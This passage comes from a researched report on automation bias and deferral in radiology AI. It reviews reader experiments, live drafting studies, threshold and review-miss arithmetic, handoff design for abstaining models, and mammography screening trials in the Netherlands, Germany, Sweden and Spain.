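Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham tested errors of omission directly. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious regions, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. In the 14 cases where the tool missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% alone and 39% with the tool.

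Eye-tracking cameras showed that the readers fixed their gaze about 6% less often on these 14 cases, and that each fixation was about 4% shorter. These changes seem too small to explain the whole drop in sensitivity, so some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the tool hadn't marked it. All the readers worked alone first, so a change in their approach between the two sessions could also explain part of the drop.

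The readers were much better at rejecting the tool's false alarms. On the 14 mammograms where the tool marked harmless tissue, specificity rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked one normal mammogram when working alone, but only two did so with the tool, even though it showed three marks. Those marks had scores of only 10% to 35%, which may have reassured the readers.

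Some of the radiologists in the aneurysm study explained why they were reassured when the program flagged nothing. Many assumed the makers of a commercial program must have tuned it to miss very little, so they worried little about aneurysms it might have overlooked. Kim and colleagues didn't test that assumption, since all the program's wrong findings in their study were false alarms.

A drafted report can lead to the same mistake, because a finding that the model misses leaves no trace in the text. The radiologist can check a wrong sentence against the image, but to catch an omission they have to search the whole image as if there were no draft, which takes up much of the time the draft was meant to save. Jabbour and colleagues found that an open abstention can also mislead clinicians.

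### How far the experiments apply to practice

A hospital can't use these experiments to estimate how many errors its own reviewers would miss. The AI was wrong in 30% of the test cases in the Dratsch and Pesapane experiments and in nearly half of the Nottingham cases, far more often than a system should be wrong once a hospital has set a threshold. Most of the experiments had ten readers or fewer, Pesapane's had only two at each level of experience, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

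These conditions could bias the results in either direction. Radiologists may take more care over real patients, in which case the experiments overstate the problem. But the experiments may also understate it, because a reader who keeps noticing mistakes has more reason to become wary than a reviewer who sees one wrong draft in 50. Sánchez treats the reader experiments as a signal that needs further testing, and points out that Dratsch's figures don't measure the size of the effect in routine screening.

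There is some evidence that the problem also occurs in real care. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, describes a study of electrocardiograms that a computer wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart drugs and blood thinners.

Clinicians may respond to advice from people much as they do to advice from AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A radiologist checking a VLM's draft may therefore make mistakes similar to those a senior doctor makes when checking a resident's.

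### Draft reports in live care

Studies of drafting tools in use are more encouraging. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, followed radiologists in a 12-hospital American health system who could start from an AI draft. They compared 11,980 X-ray reports written from a draft to 11,980 that the same radiologists had written earlier without one. The average time per report fell 15.5%, from 189 to 160 seconds. Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started from a draft, and found no significant difference in accuracy.

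The radiologists did more than sign the drafts. Their edits came to 31% of the draft's word count for a typical chest X-ray and 63% for other body parts, although many of these edits may have been stylistic.

But the study was too small to detect a modest amount of automation bias. The reviewers saw 400 reports of each kind. If 5% of the drafts contained a serious error and the radiologists missed a third of those, the drafts would add at most seven faulty reports to the 400, which would be hard to tell from chance. The team also counted later corrections and found 17 among the reports with drafts and 16 among those without, but errors are only corrected when somebody notices them. The study also wasn't randomized, and its comparison combined good drafts with bad ones.

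Aidoc released more striking results for First Read on November 30, 2026, from a preliminary study of more than 20,000 cases. Specialists who didn't know which reports were written with First Read looked for discrepancies likely to matter clinically. They found such discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports written with the tool and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-ray reports, the rates were 3.3% with the tool and 4.8% without it (Imaging Technology News, *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI*, 2026). These are the company's own figures, and the comparison is fair only if both groups had similar radiologists and similar cases. If the result holds up, it is good evidence that drafts can improve the average report.

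Reports can improve on average even when automation bias is strong. Suppose, for example, that 5% of drafts are wrong, and that these are for harder films, on which radiologists would make more mistakes even without a draft.

| | Share of films | Reports wrong without a draft | Reports wrong with a draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft is right | 95% | 4.5% | 2% |
| Draft is wrong | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| All films | 100% | 5.0% | 3.9% |

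The drafts cut the overall error rate by about a fifth, so they would count as a success in a study like Aidoc's. But on films with a wrong draft, the radiologists make nearly three times as many errors as they would alone, and those films now account for half of the remaining errors. To set a threshold, a hospital needs the 40% figure, which studies that report only averages don't provide.

Radiologists catch many of the mistakes that AI makes in routine use. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* describes a study of CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. The AI and the radiologist disagreed on 2.18% of scans, and the radiologist was right in 77% of those. Among 3,137 scans that showed a clot, the radiologist alone identified it in 12.5% and the AI alone in 3%. Radiologists evidently found nearly 400 clots even though the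 AI hadn't flagged them. However, studying disagreements doesn't reveal the clots that both missed, which are the cases where automation bias would cause harm.

### Heatmaps, explanations and training

In Pesapane's study, the most promising test of a remedy, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: alone, with the AI's suggested grade, and with the grade plus a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the AI. When they saw an altered grade first, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without the heatmap and 17.8% with it. Among the least experienced, the rate fell from 41.7% to 20.0%.

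That is a large improvement, but there are two reasons to expect a smaller one in practice. The heatmaps came in the last session, when the radiologists had already read the same mammograms twice. The researchers also seem to have altered only the grades. If the heatmaps still reflected the program's original assessment, the radiologists could have spotted false grades by noticing that the two didn't match. When a program makes a genuine mistake, its heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may make the mistake look better supported. A heatmap is also unlikely to draw attention to a cancer the program has overlooked.

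An initial reading without AI, which AuntMinnieEurope mentions as another possible safeguard, made little difference in the same experiment. In half of the altered cases, the radiologists made their own assessment before seeing the AI's grade. In 33.9% of these, they changed a correct assessment to match the wrong grade, almost as often as they followed it when they saw it first. Reading first still leaves a record of the radiologist's original assessment, so the hospital can find out how often these changes happen.

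Written explanations, which a VLM can produce for any answer, have a similar drawback. Jiyoung Song's team at Seoul National University Hospital had ten readers assess 100 chest cases with suggestions and reasons from OpenAI models. GPT-4o, which received the images, was right in 27% of cases, while GPT-5, which received radiologists' descriptions instead, was right in 76%. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that better reasons made readers less likely to reject a right suggestion but more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71, where 1 means no effect). For one patient with a mass in the chest wall, the model gave a persuasive argument for the wrong tumor, and four of five readers accepted that diagnosis.

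Dratsch has suggested showing readers the probability of each AI output, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Song's results offer some support for this, since readers made better use of suggestions from a more confident model. But showing probabilities would help least with the errors that a threshold lets through, because if a hospital accepts only answers scored at 90% or above, its reviewers will see a high number beside every answer, including the wrong ones.

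Telling clinicians to be careful doesn't seem to be enough. In chest X-ray research that *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes, clinicians followed wrong advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable. Longer training may not solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and were free to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases.

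The physicians given flawed advice scored 14.0 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning, after adjustment. If they did as well as the others on the three cases with sound advice, they must have scored about 28 points lower on the other three. The trial had no untrained group, as Sánchez notes, so it doesn't show that training is useless; untrained physicians might have done even worse.

Clinical expertise has the best record of protecting readers from the AI's errors. In Song's study, more expert readers had about half the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion, and experience also helped in the mammography and aneurysm studies. The protection was incomplete in both mammography experiments that planted subtle or plausible errors. It is also less certain when the AI misses a finding. The Nottingham readers, who according to Sánchez worked in the National Health Service's breast screening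 program, still missed most of the cancers that the AI had missed.

Clinicians may also lose expertise if they rely on the software. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, whose centers introduced AI that marks polyps during colonoscopy. In procedures without the AI, the share of patients in whom they found a precancerous polyp fell from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% in the three months after. Different patients or seasonal changes might explain the drop, and nobody knows whether it would last. But a hospital that measures its reviewers' skill only before launch can't assume it will stay the same.

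### What the threshold can assume about review

If r is the selective risk and m is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer fails to correct, then:

share of accepted answers that reach patients wrong = r × m

This leaves out right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on written cases, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

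A hospital that estimates m from how well its radiologists read without AI may set its selective risk too high, because the estimate ignores how the model's answer affects their reading. Suppose the hospital wants at most 1% of accepted "normal" answers to reach patients wrong, and its radiologists find 71% of the relevant disease when they read alone. It would take m to be 29% and allow a selective risk of 1% ÷ 0.29, or 3.4%. If seeing "normal" on the screen cuts their detection rate to 39%, as in the Nottingham experiment, m is 61% and 2.1% of the answers would reach patients wrong, about twice the limit. The Nottingham cases were unusually difficult, so the true figures would differ, but the method would have the same flaw.

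The safer choice is to set m at 100%, so that the error budget applies to the model's answers before anyone reviews them. Any errors the reviewer catches then reduce the harm further. However, this makes the limit harder to meet. In the earlier example with 600 labelled films, a threshold that accepted half of them met a 5% limit, but none of the five thresholds would meet a 1% limit. That hospital would have to label more films or have radiologists read every case without the model's answer.

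A hospital that wants to rely on its reviewers has to measure m on answers known to be wrong. To show with 95% confidence that reviewers miss fewer than 20% of wrong answers, it would need a sample of 30 wrong answers in which they missed no more than two. At a selective risk of 5%, collecting those 30 would take about 600 accepted answers, and someone other than the reviewer would have to identify the wrong ones. Misses may also cluster among a few difficult films or tired reviewers, so the required sample is probably larger.

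The hospital should measure missed findings and false alarms separately. In Nottingham, the readers dismissed many of the tool's false alarms but overlooked most of the cancers it had missed, so averaging the two results would have made their review look safer than it was. For a finding such as a large pneumothorax, which can be fatal if missed, the hospital should set the limit on wrong "normal" answers as if clinicians would catch none of them.

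## How clinicians act when the model hands a case over

A deferral policy depends on a forecast of how well clinicians will handle the cases they receive. Researchers usually base that forecast on past decisions that clinicians made with no model involved, and assume that the same clinicians would decide the same way after being told that the model had abstained. The CoDoC simulations relied on this assumption, and so did Sun and colleagues, whose radiologists had read the films without any such message.

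If the assumption is wrong, the threshold is wrong too. In the worked example on costs, if the message raised the clinician's miss rate from 10% to 13.5%, the top of the handoff band would fall from 18.6% to 15.1%.

### The direct test

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on 259 clinicians from nine American states. Their paper, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, is a revised version of the study mentioned earlier. Each clinician worked through nine written cases, drawn from a pool of 45 based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included a chest X-ray, laboratory results and examination findings. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these or none. The clinicians rated how likely each condition was and chose whether to give its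 standard treatment.

Clinicians saw the first three cases without AI. In the other six, 125 clinicians saw a classifier's score for all three conditions, and 134 saw the same display with some scores replaced by the message "the model defers to you". These 134 first had to confirm that a deferral gave no information about whether the patient had the condition.

The team used the known diagnoses, not a real abstention rule, to pick out 28 of the 135 scores. The classifier was right on only about 10% of these. The other 107 scores, about 91% of them right, stayed visible to everyone. The table covers only the 28 selected scores.

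| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnosis: disease missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diagnosis: false positives | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Treatment: accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment: needed but not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treatment: given but not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong scores restored nearly all of the lost diagnostic accuracy and some of the lost treatment accuracy. The first version of the paper showed the same pattern, with diagnostic accuracy of 66% without AI, 56% with the wrong scores shown and 64% with them hidden. But when the scores were hidden, clinicians missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than they did without AI. Only the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

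Accuracy weights misses and false positives equally, so it can recover while misses rise. At the diagnosis rates in the table, clinicians without AI who saw 100 patients with a condition and 100 without it would make 39 misses and 28 false positives, or 67 errors. With the scores hidden, they would make 46 misses and 21 false positives, also 67 errors. Tang and Chen cite the study as evidence that deferral moves errors elsewhere instead of removing them.

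The exchange is bad if misses do more harm than false alarms. With the weights used earlier, 100 for a miss and 5 for a false alarm, the total harm is 4,040 without AI, 4,620 with the wrong scores shown and 4,705 with them hidden. The last two totals are too close to rank, given the uncertainty in the rates, but a hospital that used those weights would have little reason to think that hiding the scores had helped.

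In the randomized comparison between the two groups that used the AI, hiding the wrong scores removed false positives, but both groups missed disease about equally often. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have taken "the model defers to you" as a hint that disease was absent, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean this. They also suggest that the scores still on the screen made the other conditions come to mind more easily.

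The order of the cases is another possible cause. The cases without AI always came first, so every comparison with "no AI" also compares early cases with later ones. Tiredness probably doesn't fully explain the result, because for the 107 accurate scores the share of missed treatments fell slightly, from 15% without AI to 11% in the group with deferrals. But those clinicians had accurate scores to help them, which could have masked some fatigue.

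Experience with decision-support software may limit the rise in missed treatments when a model defers. Missed treatments rose from 35% without AI to 37% with deferrals among clinicians who had used such software before, and from 30% to 43% among the rest. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test subgroups properly. Longer medical training alone didn't seem to help, since missed treatments rose by 11 percentage points among physicians and 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

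The cases were online, took about 20 minutes in total, and didn't affect any patient's care. The AI was a classifier with three scores. A VLM that withheld one sentence of a drafted report would leave far more text on the screen, which might make the gap easier to overlook. The study had no group in which the AI withheld all three scores, or withheld some without a message, so the results can't show which part of the handoff led to the misses.

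### What the clinician should see

Telling people that the model had abstained made them more accurate in an earlier experiment. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 online participants whether wildlife-camera photographs that a model had deferred contained an animal. Participants were right 61.9% of the time with a note that the model had deferred, and 58.4% without one. The team thinks the note made people concentrate harder.

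This may not contradict the clinical study. Bondi's team measured accuracy, which can hide a rise in misses, and their participants were not experts in the task. Their model also withheld its whole answer, so no other findings competed for attention. A hospital can hardly conceal a deferral, because clinicians will notice a missing score or know that their worklist contains only deferred films, but it can choose the wording. "Pneumothorax: not assessed, please check" seems safer than "the model defers to you", but it is untested. Jabbour's clinicians had to confirm a statement that made much the same point, and it did not prevent the misses.

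There is better evidence for hiding the model's answer when it defers. Bondi and colleagues found that participants were 57.8% accurate when they saw the model's prediction and 60.2% accurate when they didn't. On photographs the model had got wrong, showing its answer without saying that it had deferred lowered accuracy to 41.9%, compared with about 51% under the other arrangements. Participants tended to struggle with the same photographs as the model, so they were least sure of themselves when its answer was wrong.

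The chest X-ray simulation by Sun and colleagues supports showing clinicians the model's answer, but that system had learned which findings the answer helped with. A hospital without such evidence for a particular finding should hand the case over without the model's answer.

A shortlist of diagnoses is a compromise between showing the model's answer and showing nothing. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), conformal prediction sets for cancer classification contained the right class in 79.7% of the cases where the model's top choice was wrong. One breast cancer set listed "indeterminate" and two subtypes that differ in HER2, a protein that guides treatment, so a clinician who saw it would know to order a HER2 test. But when the set left out the right class, as it did in the other 20.3% of those cases, a clinician who trusted it might not look beyond it.

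It is unclear whether shortlists improve clinicians' decisions on deferred cases. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that even the best way for a person to use a shortlist is not well defined. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) leaves a trial with radiologists to future work.

The handoff could also include a reason. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 599 members of the public a mix of correct answers, false answers and refusals. Explaining a refusal made people more satisfied with it only when refusals were rare. Participants also preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so satisfaction is a poor guide to what a hospital should display. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) found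 only one earlier work on explaining why a model had rejected a case.

A reason for abstaining is most useful when it leads someone to act differently, for example by retaking a blurred film or searching the archive for an earlier one. "Unsure between pneumonia and collapsed lung" is a shortlist of diagnoses and carries the same risk as any other shortlist. None of these experiments tested how reasons affect clinical decisions.

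Asking clinicians to record their own judgement first matters only if a shortlist or other findings will follow. If the handoff contains only the image and the patient's details, there is nothing to hold back. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), all participants answered before seeing any advice, so the experiment can't show whether the order helps. In the mammography experiment described earlier, reading the mammogram first did little to stop radiologists from switching to a wrong grade.

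The hardest choice is whether to keep the model's other findings visible. Hiding them would stop them from drawing attention away from the withheld finding, if that is what happened in Jabbour's study, but it would also remove useful information. When the model's scores were accurate, treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 83% in the group with deferrals. A hospital could get some of both benefits by asking the clinician for a yes or no on the withheld finding before revealing the rest. For the woman with the fever and the cough, the radiologist would enter whether there is a pneumothorax before seeing the draft's sentences on the effusion and the hazy patch. This sequence is a reasonable guess, but it hasn't been tested.

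Abstention can affect how people treat the answers a model does give. Wolczynski's team had 455 members of the public make financial decisions with an AI adviser. For some participants, the adviser withheld its advice on two of the first six decisions. On the last two decisions, participants who considered themselves knowledgeable took the advice 53% of the time if the adviser had withheld it earlier, and 38% if the adviser had always given it. Among the other participants, the figures were 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance.

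All of that advice was sound, so the experiment doesn't show whether the confident participants would also have accepted more bad advice. The comparison group had also received two extra recommendations to pick a different option, which may have made them less willing to accept the advice. If radiologists react the same way, a model that abstains could make them less critical of its remaining answers. The hospital should therefore measure how many wrong answers its reviewers catch with abstention switched on.

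### A worklist of unusual cases

Deferral also changes the mix of films that a clinician reads. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, trained three deferral systems on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a pneumothorax. When the systems handed off roughly a tenth of all films, they handed off 38% to 48% of those with a pneumothorax. At 48%, about 14% of the films on the clinician's worklist would show a pneumothorax.

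Sending those patients to a clinician is welcome, but the changed mix of cases may affect how the clinician reads them. In a separate test, 226 members of the public sorted galaxy images into smooth and non-smooth. They got 72% of the smooth ones right when half the images were smooth, and 62% when nine in ten were. After a long run of identical answers, people seemed to doubt themselves and switch when they shouldn't have. Research on visual search has found a different bias, in which people overlook rare targets, including cancers in breast screening. On that account, disease would be easier to catch in a worklist that contains more of it.

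Pesenti and colleagues didn't test radiologists, so it's unclear which effect would matter more on a worklist of X-rays. They suggest warning people that the mix of cases may be uneven. A hospital could go further and post the share of recently handed-off patients who turned out to have the disease.

### How many reads the policy creates

At 200 studies a day, raising the deferral rate from 40% to 60% increases the number of studies clinicians must read from 80 to 120. Their workload grows by half, while the model's coverage falls by a third, from 60% to 40%. A stricter threshold could cause this increase, and so could a new scanner whose films fail the input checks.

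A radiologist who reads 12 films an hour can read 96 in an eight-hour shift. If the model hands over 80 films spread across the shift, the simple queueing model used earlier gives an average turnaround of 30 minutes. If it hands over 120, the radiologist falls 24 films behind each day and has 120 unread after five days. A second radiologist sharing that queue would bring the average turnaround to about eight minutes. A single radiologist can keep up only if the deferral rate stays below 48%, and the rate must be 40% or less to keep average turnaround within half an hour.

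These figures apply if accepted answers go out without human review. If a radiologist checks every draft anyway, the change is much smaller. At the speeds in the 12-hospital study (189 seconds per report without a draft and 160 with one), going from 80 to 120 reports written from scratch adds about 19 minutes to a total of nine and a half hours. The real increase would be larger, because deferred films tend to be harder.

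A backlog can also delay the discovery of a problem with the model, even when that problem caused the backlog. In the system that *To Defer or Not to Defer?* studies, a deferred case gets a label only after the expert has handled it, so a hospital that uses its handoffs to check the model would wait longer for those labels when the queue is long.

### Who takes the case, and what happens if nobody can

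The experiments on deferral leave out most of what happens between the model's handoff message and the clinician's reading of the case, so the rules here are based on reasoning rather than trials.

Each case needs one named recipient who is on duty, and that person has to accept it. A film sent to "radiology" can sit unread while everyone assumes a colleague has it. The case should stay open until a clinician signs a result, and if the recipient's shift ends before then, it should pass to another named person. Meanwhile, the doctor who ordered the film needs to see "awaiting a radiologist" rather than a blank.

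The time limit should depend on the most dangerous condition still in question, and the clock should start when the scanner takes the image. Otherwise a case could spend an hour waiting for an earlier film and then join the queue as if it were new. If the limit for a possible large pneumothorax is 30 minutes, the system might page the duty radiologist, then page a second doctor if there is no reply after ten minutes. The second doctor would have ten minutes to accept, leaving ten minutes for the read.

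When the limit expires, the system must not release the answer it withheld. In the earlier example with 600 labelled films, 8% of the answers scored between 70% and 80% were wrong, as were 16% of those scored between 60% and 70%, compared with 2% of the accepted answers. Lowering the threshold on a busy night would release the same withheld answers, and the certificate would not cover them.

If nobody in radiology is available to read an urgent film, it should go to the doctor treating the patient, with a clear statement that no radiologist has seen it. That doctor can examine the patient, look at the film and treat a suspected emergency without waiting. The hospital can also pay an outside service to read such films, if the two have agreed in advance who will phone whom with the result. Routine films can wait until morning if their time limit allows and somebody is responsible for them when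 the day shift starts.

Sun and colleagues suggest that in these hours, when the clinicians present may not have the right specialty, AI could also identify which films an available doctor can read safely with its help. Their human readers were all radiologists, so the idea still needs to be tested on the emergency doctors and junior staff who would read the films. Until then, a hospital shouldn't count a non-specialist with AI help as equivalent to a radiologist when it sets the threshold for the night.

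## Evidence from mammography, where AI and radiologists already divide cases

Breast screening offers the best evidence on how deferral works with real patients. The AI systems used there are image classifiers, not VLMs. They score mammograms for signs of cancer, and screening gives them advantages that most VLMs would lack.

### Why screening is easier to study

A screening radiologist decides whether a woman should come back for more tests. In most European programs, two radiologists make this decision independently. The Dutch program screened 874,391 women in 2024, recalled 2.3% of them and found 6,303 cancers (Gommers, 2026, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*). If the two readers disagree, one of them looks again, and a third radiologist may make the final decision.

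Double reading gives researchers two human decisions on every exam, data that learning-to-defer methods need and hospitals rarely have. Researchers can check both readers against later diagnoses. Each year about 2,200 Dutch women are diagnosed with breast cancer within two years of a normal screening result. Some of these interval cancers were too new or too well hidden to see on the screening mammogram, but studies have found that 17% to 58% were visible in hindsight.

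The Dutch figures add up to only about 10 cancers per 1,000 women screened, so overall accuracy is not very informative. Researchers instead report the detection rate (cancers found per 1,000 women screened) and the recall rate.

### Letting the model decide only when it is certain

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a deferral rule that Sarah Verboom's team at Radboud University Medical Center tested on 41,469 past exams from the Dutch program. The model gave each exam a probability of malignancy and an uncertainty score. If the uncertainty was high, two radiologists read the exam as usual; otherwise, the model's probability alone determined whether to recall the woman.

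The best uncertainty score was the entropy of the model's average probability of malignancy, p, for the most suspicious region of the mammogram:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is zero when p is 0% or 100% and reaches its maximum of 1 at 50%. H depends only on p, so a limit on H works like a pair of thresholds on p. A limit of 0.57, for example, would accept regions with a probability below about 13% or above about 87%.

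The team set its thresholds on half of the women and tested them on the other half. The model decided 38% of the exams. The hybrid rule found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 for standard double reading, and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000, compared with 23.9. RSNA also gives the hybrid's recall rate as 23.6. Some news reports print all these rates as percentages, which makes them ten times too high.

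This result depended on the uncertainty score. Without radiologists, the model would have had to recall 52.8 women per 1,000 to find about as many cancers. A hybrid that ignored uncertainty and sent radiologists the exams with the highest malignancy scores had to send them 91.1% of exams to match double reading.

The model separated cancers from healthy breasts much better when its predictions were certain, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.87 when they were uncertain. Cancer was slightly more common in the exams with certain predictions, at 9.8 per 1,000 compared with 8.6, so certainty wasn't limited to healthy breasts. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain result. Verboom said in Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that radiologists also made more mistakes on the uncertain exams. A handoff rule that used the radiologists'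 average error rate would therefore overestimate the benefit of handing off those exams.

The model would have dismissed only one cancer that the radiologists had found, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts (ductal carcinoma in situ, or DCIS) in a 52-year-old woman. One of the two original readers had also called that mammogram normal. But the exams classed as certain in the test half contained only about 70 cancers found at screening. By the binomial formula for certified thresholds, one miss in 70 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 6.6%.

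The model would have made about 19% of the recalls, or 4.5 per 1,000 women screened, without a radiologist. Verboom noted that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggested that radiologists could review the model's recalls too. This would add fewer than five exams per 1,000 to the 619 they already read. Radiologists still wouldn't read the exams the model cleared, which are nearly all of the exams it decided.

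All the exams came from one screening unit, and the radiologists made their decisions before the rule existed. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the method should apply elsewhere but that the numbers would differ, for instance in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each exam. *Reducing Mammography Workload by Nearly 40 Percent* (Hall, 2025) reports that the team's next step was a prospective study of 84,000 Dutch women.

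### Decision referral in Germany

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed a similar rule called decision referral, which uses two thresholds on the model's cancer score. The model clears exams below the lower threshold as normal and triggers a "safety net" warning for exams above the upper one. A radiologist decides the rest without seeing the model's score.

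The team set the thresholds on exams from six German screening sites. They then tested them on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two other sites, weighted to match a real screening population. The table shows some of the settings.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams correctly cleared by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
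| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, more exams cleared and fewer warnings | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, fewer exams cleared and more warnings | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The model alone was worse than the average radiologist on both measures, but adding it improved both in the main setting. This was possible because the model's mistakes were concentrated in cases it gave middling scores, and the rule sent those cases to a radiologist.

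The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every cleared exam and every warning. It also included only cancers found at screening, so it couldn't count those that both readers had missed. Vara, the company that makes the software, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

Vara's software then went into routine use, with radiologists free to disagree with it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study that followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The software tagged 56.7% of the exams as normal, but radiologists still read them. The safety net was active on another 1.5%. To limit automation bias, its warning appeared only after a radiologist had judged the exam unsuspicious.

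Radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the AI viewer, so the women were not randomly assigned to groups. An exam counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the viewer. Some radiologists used it for the exams tagged normal, then switched to other software for the rest. To correct for this, the team adjusted for the AI's tag and for which radiologists read the exam, and gave the most weight to exams that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI.

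| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and recall was no worse. The recall result depends heavily on the adjustment, since the raw recall rate was 16% higher in the AI group. The detection result held up in several checks, including a placebo comparison that, as expected, showed almost no effect. The groups could still have differed in other ways, which randomization would have made unlikely.

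The safety net accounts for much of the gain. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of all cancers in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although a second reader might have caught some of them. It won't be clear how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings involved cancer until the follow-up results arrive.

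More than half of the increase in detected cancers was in ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Some of these growths would never have caused harm, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment.

PRAIM also gives some idea of what would happen if nobody read the exams tagged normal. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women despite a normal tag and found cancer in 20 of them. Leaving those exams unread would have missed the 20 cancers and spared 1,885 women a false alarm, about 94 for each missed cancer. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, with 15.0% fewer recalls.

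The share of reading time saved would be smaller than the share of exams tagged normal. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on an exam tagged normal and 67 seconds on any other, so exams tagged normal made up 59% of the AI group but only about 46% of the reading time.

The tag may also have made radiologists less careful. Among exams tagged normal, they found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.23 per 1,000 in the control group. These rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and the radiologists' choice of viewer could explain the difference. If the tag did cause the difference, the model missed more cancers in the AI group than the 20 that radiologists found.

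### Randomized evidence from Sweden

The MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, which avoided the problem of radiologists choosing when to use AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the AI group, one radiologist read exams with a risk score of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas.

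| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarizes. Reading workload fell by 44%. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. That difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The trial narrowly met its goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20%.

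MASAI is strong evidence that a risk score can direct radiologists' time. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial is not evidence that a model's "normal" result can be accepted without a radiologist's review. Removing a second reader can't by itself find more cancers, so the gain in detection probably came from the marks on the images, the risk scores or both. The trial can't separate the effect of these aids from the effect of the triage.

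A Spanish trial came closer to testing autonomous use. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues ran two reading strategies in parallel on 31,301 women. In one, AI cleared low-risk exams without a radiologist, and two radiologists read each of the remaining exams with AI support. Those remaining exams were about a third of the total, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

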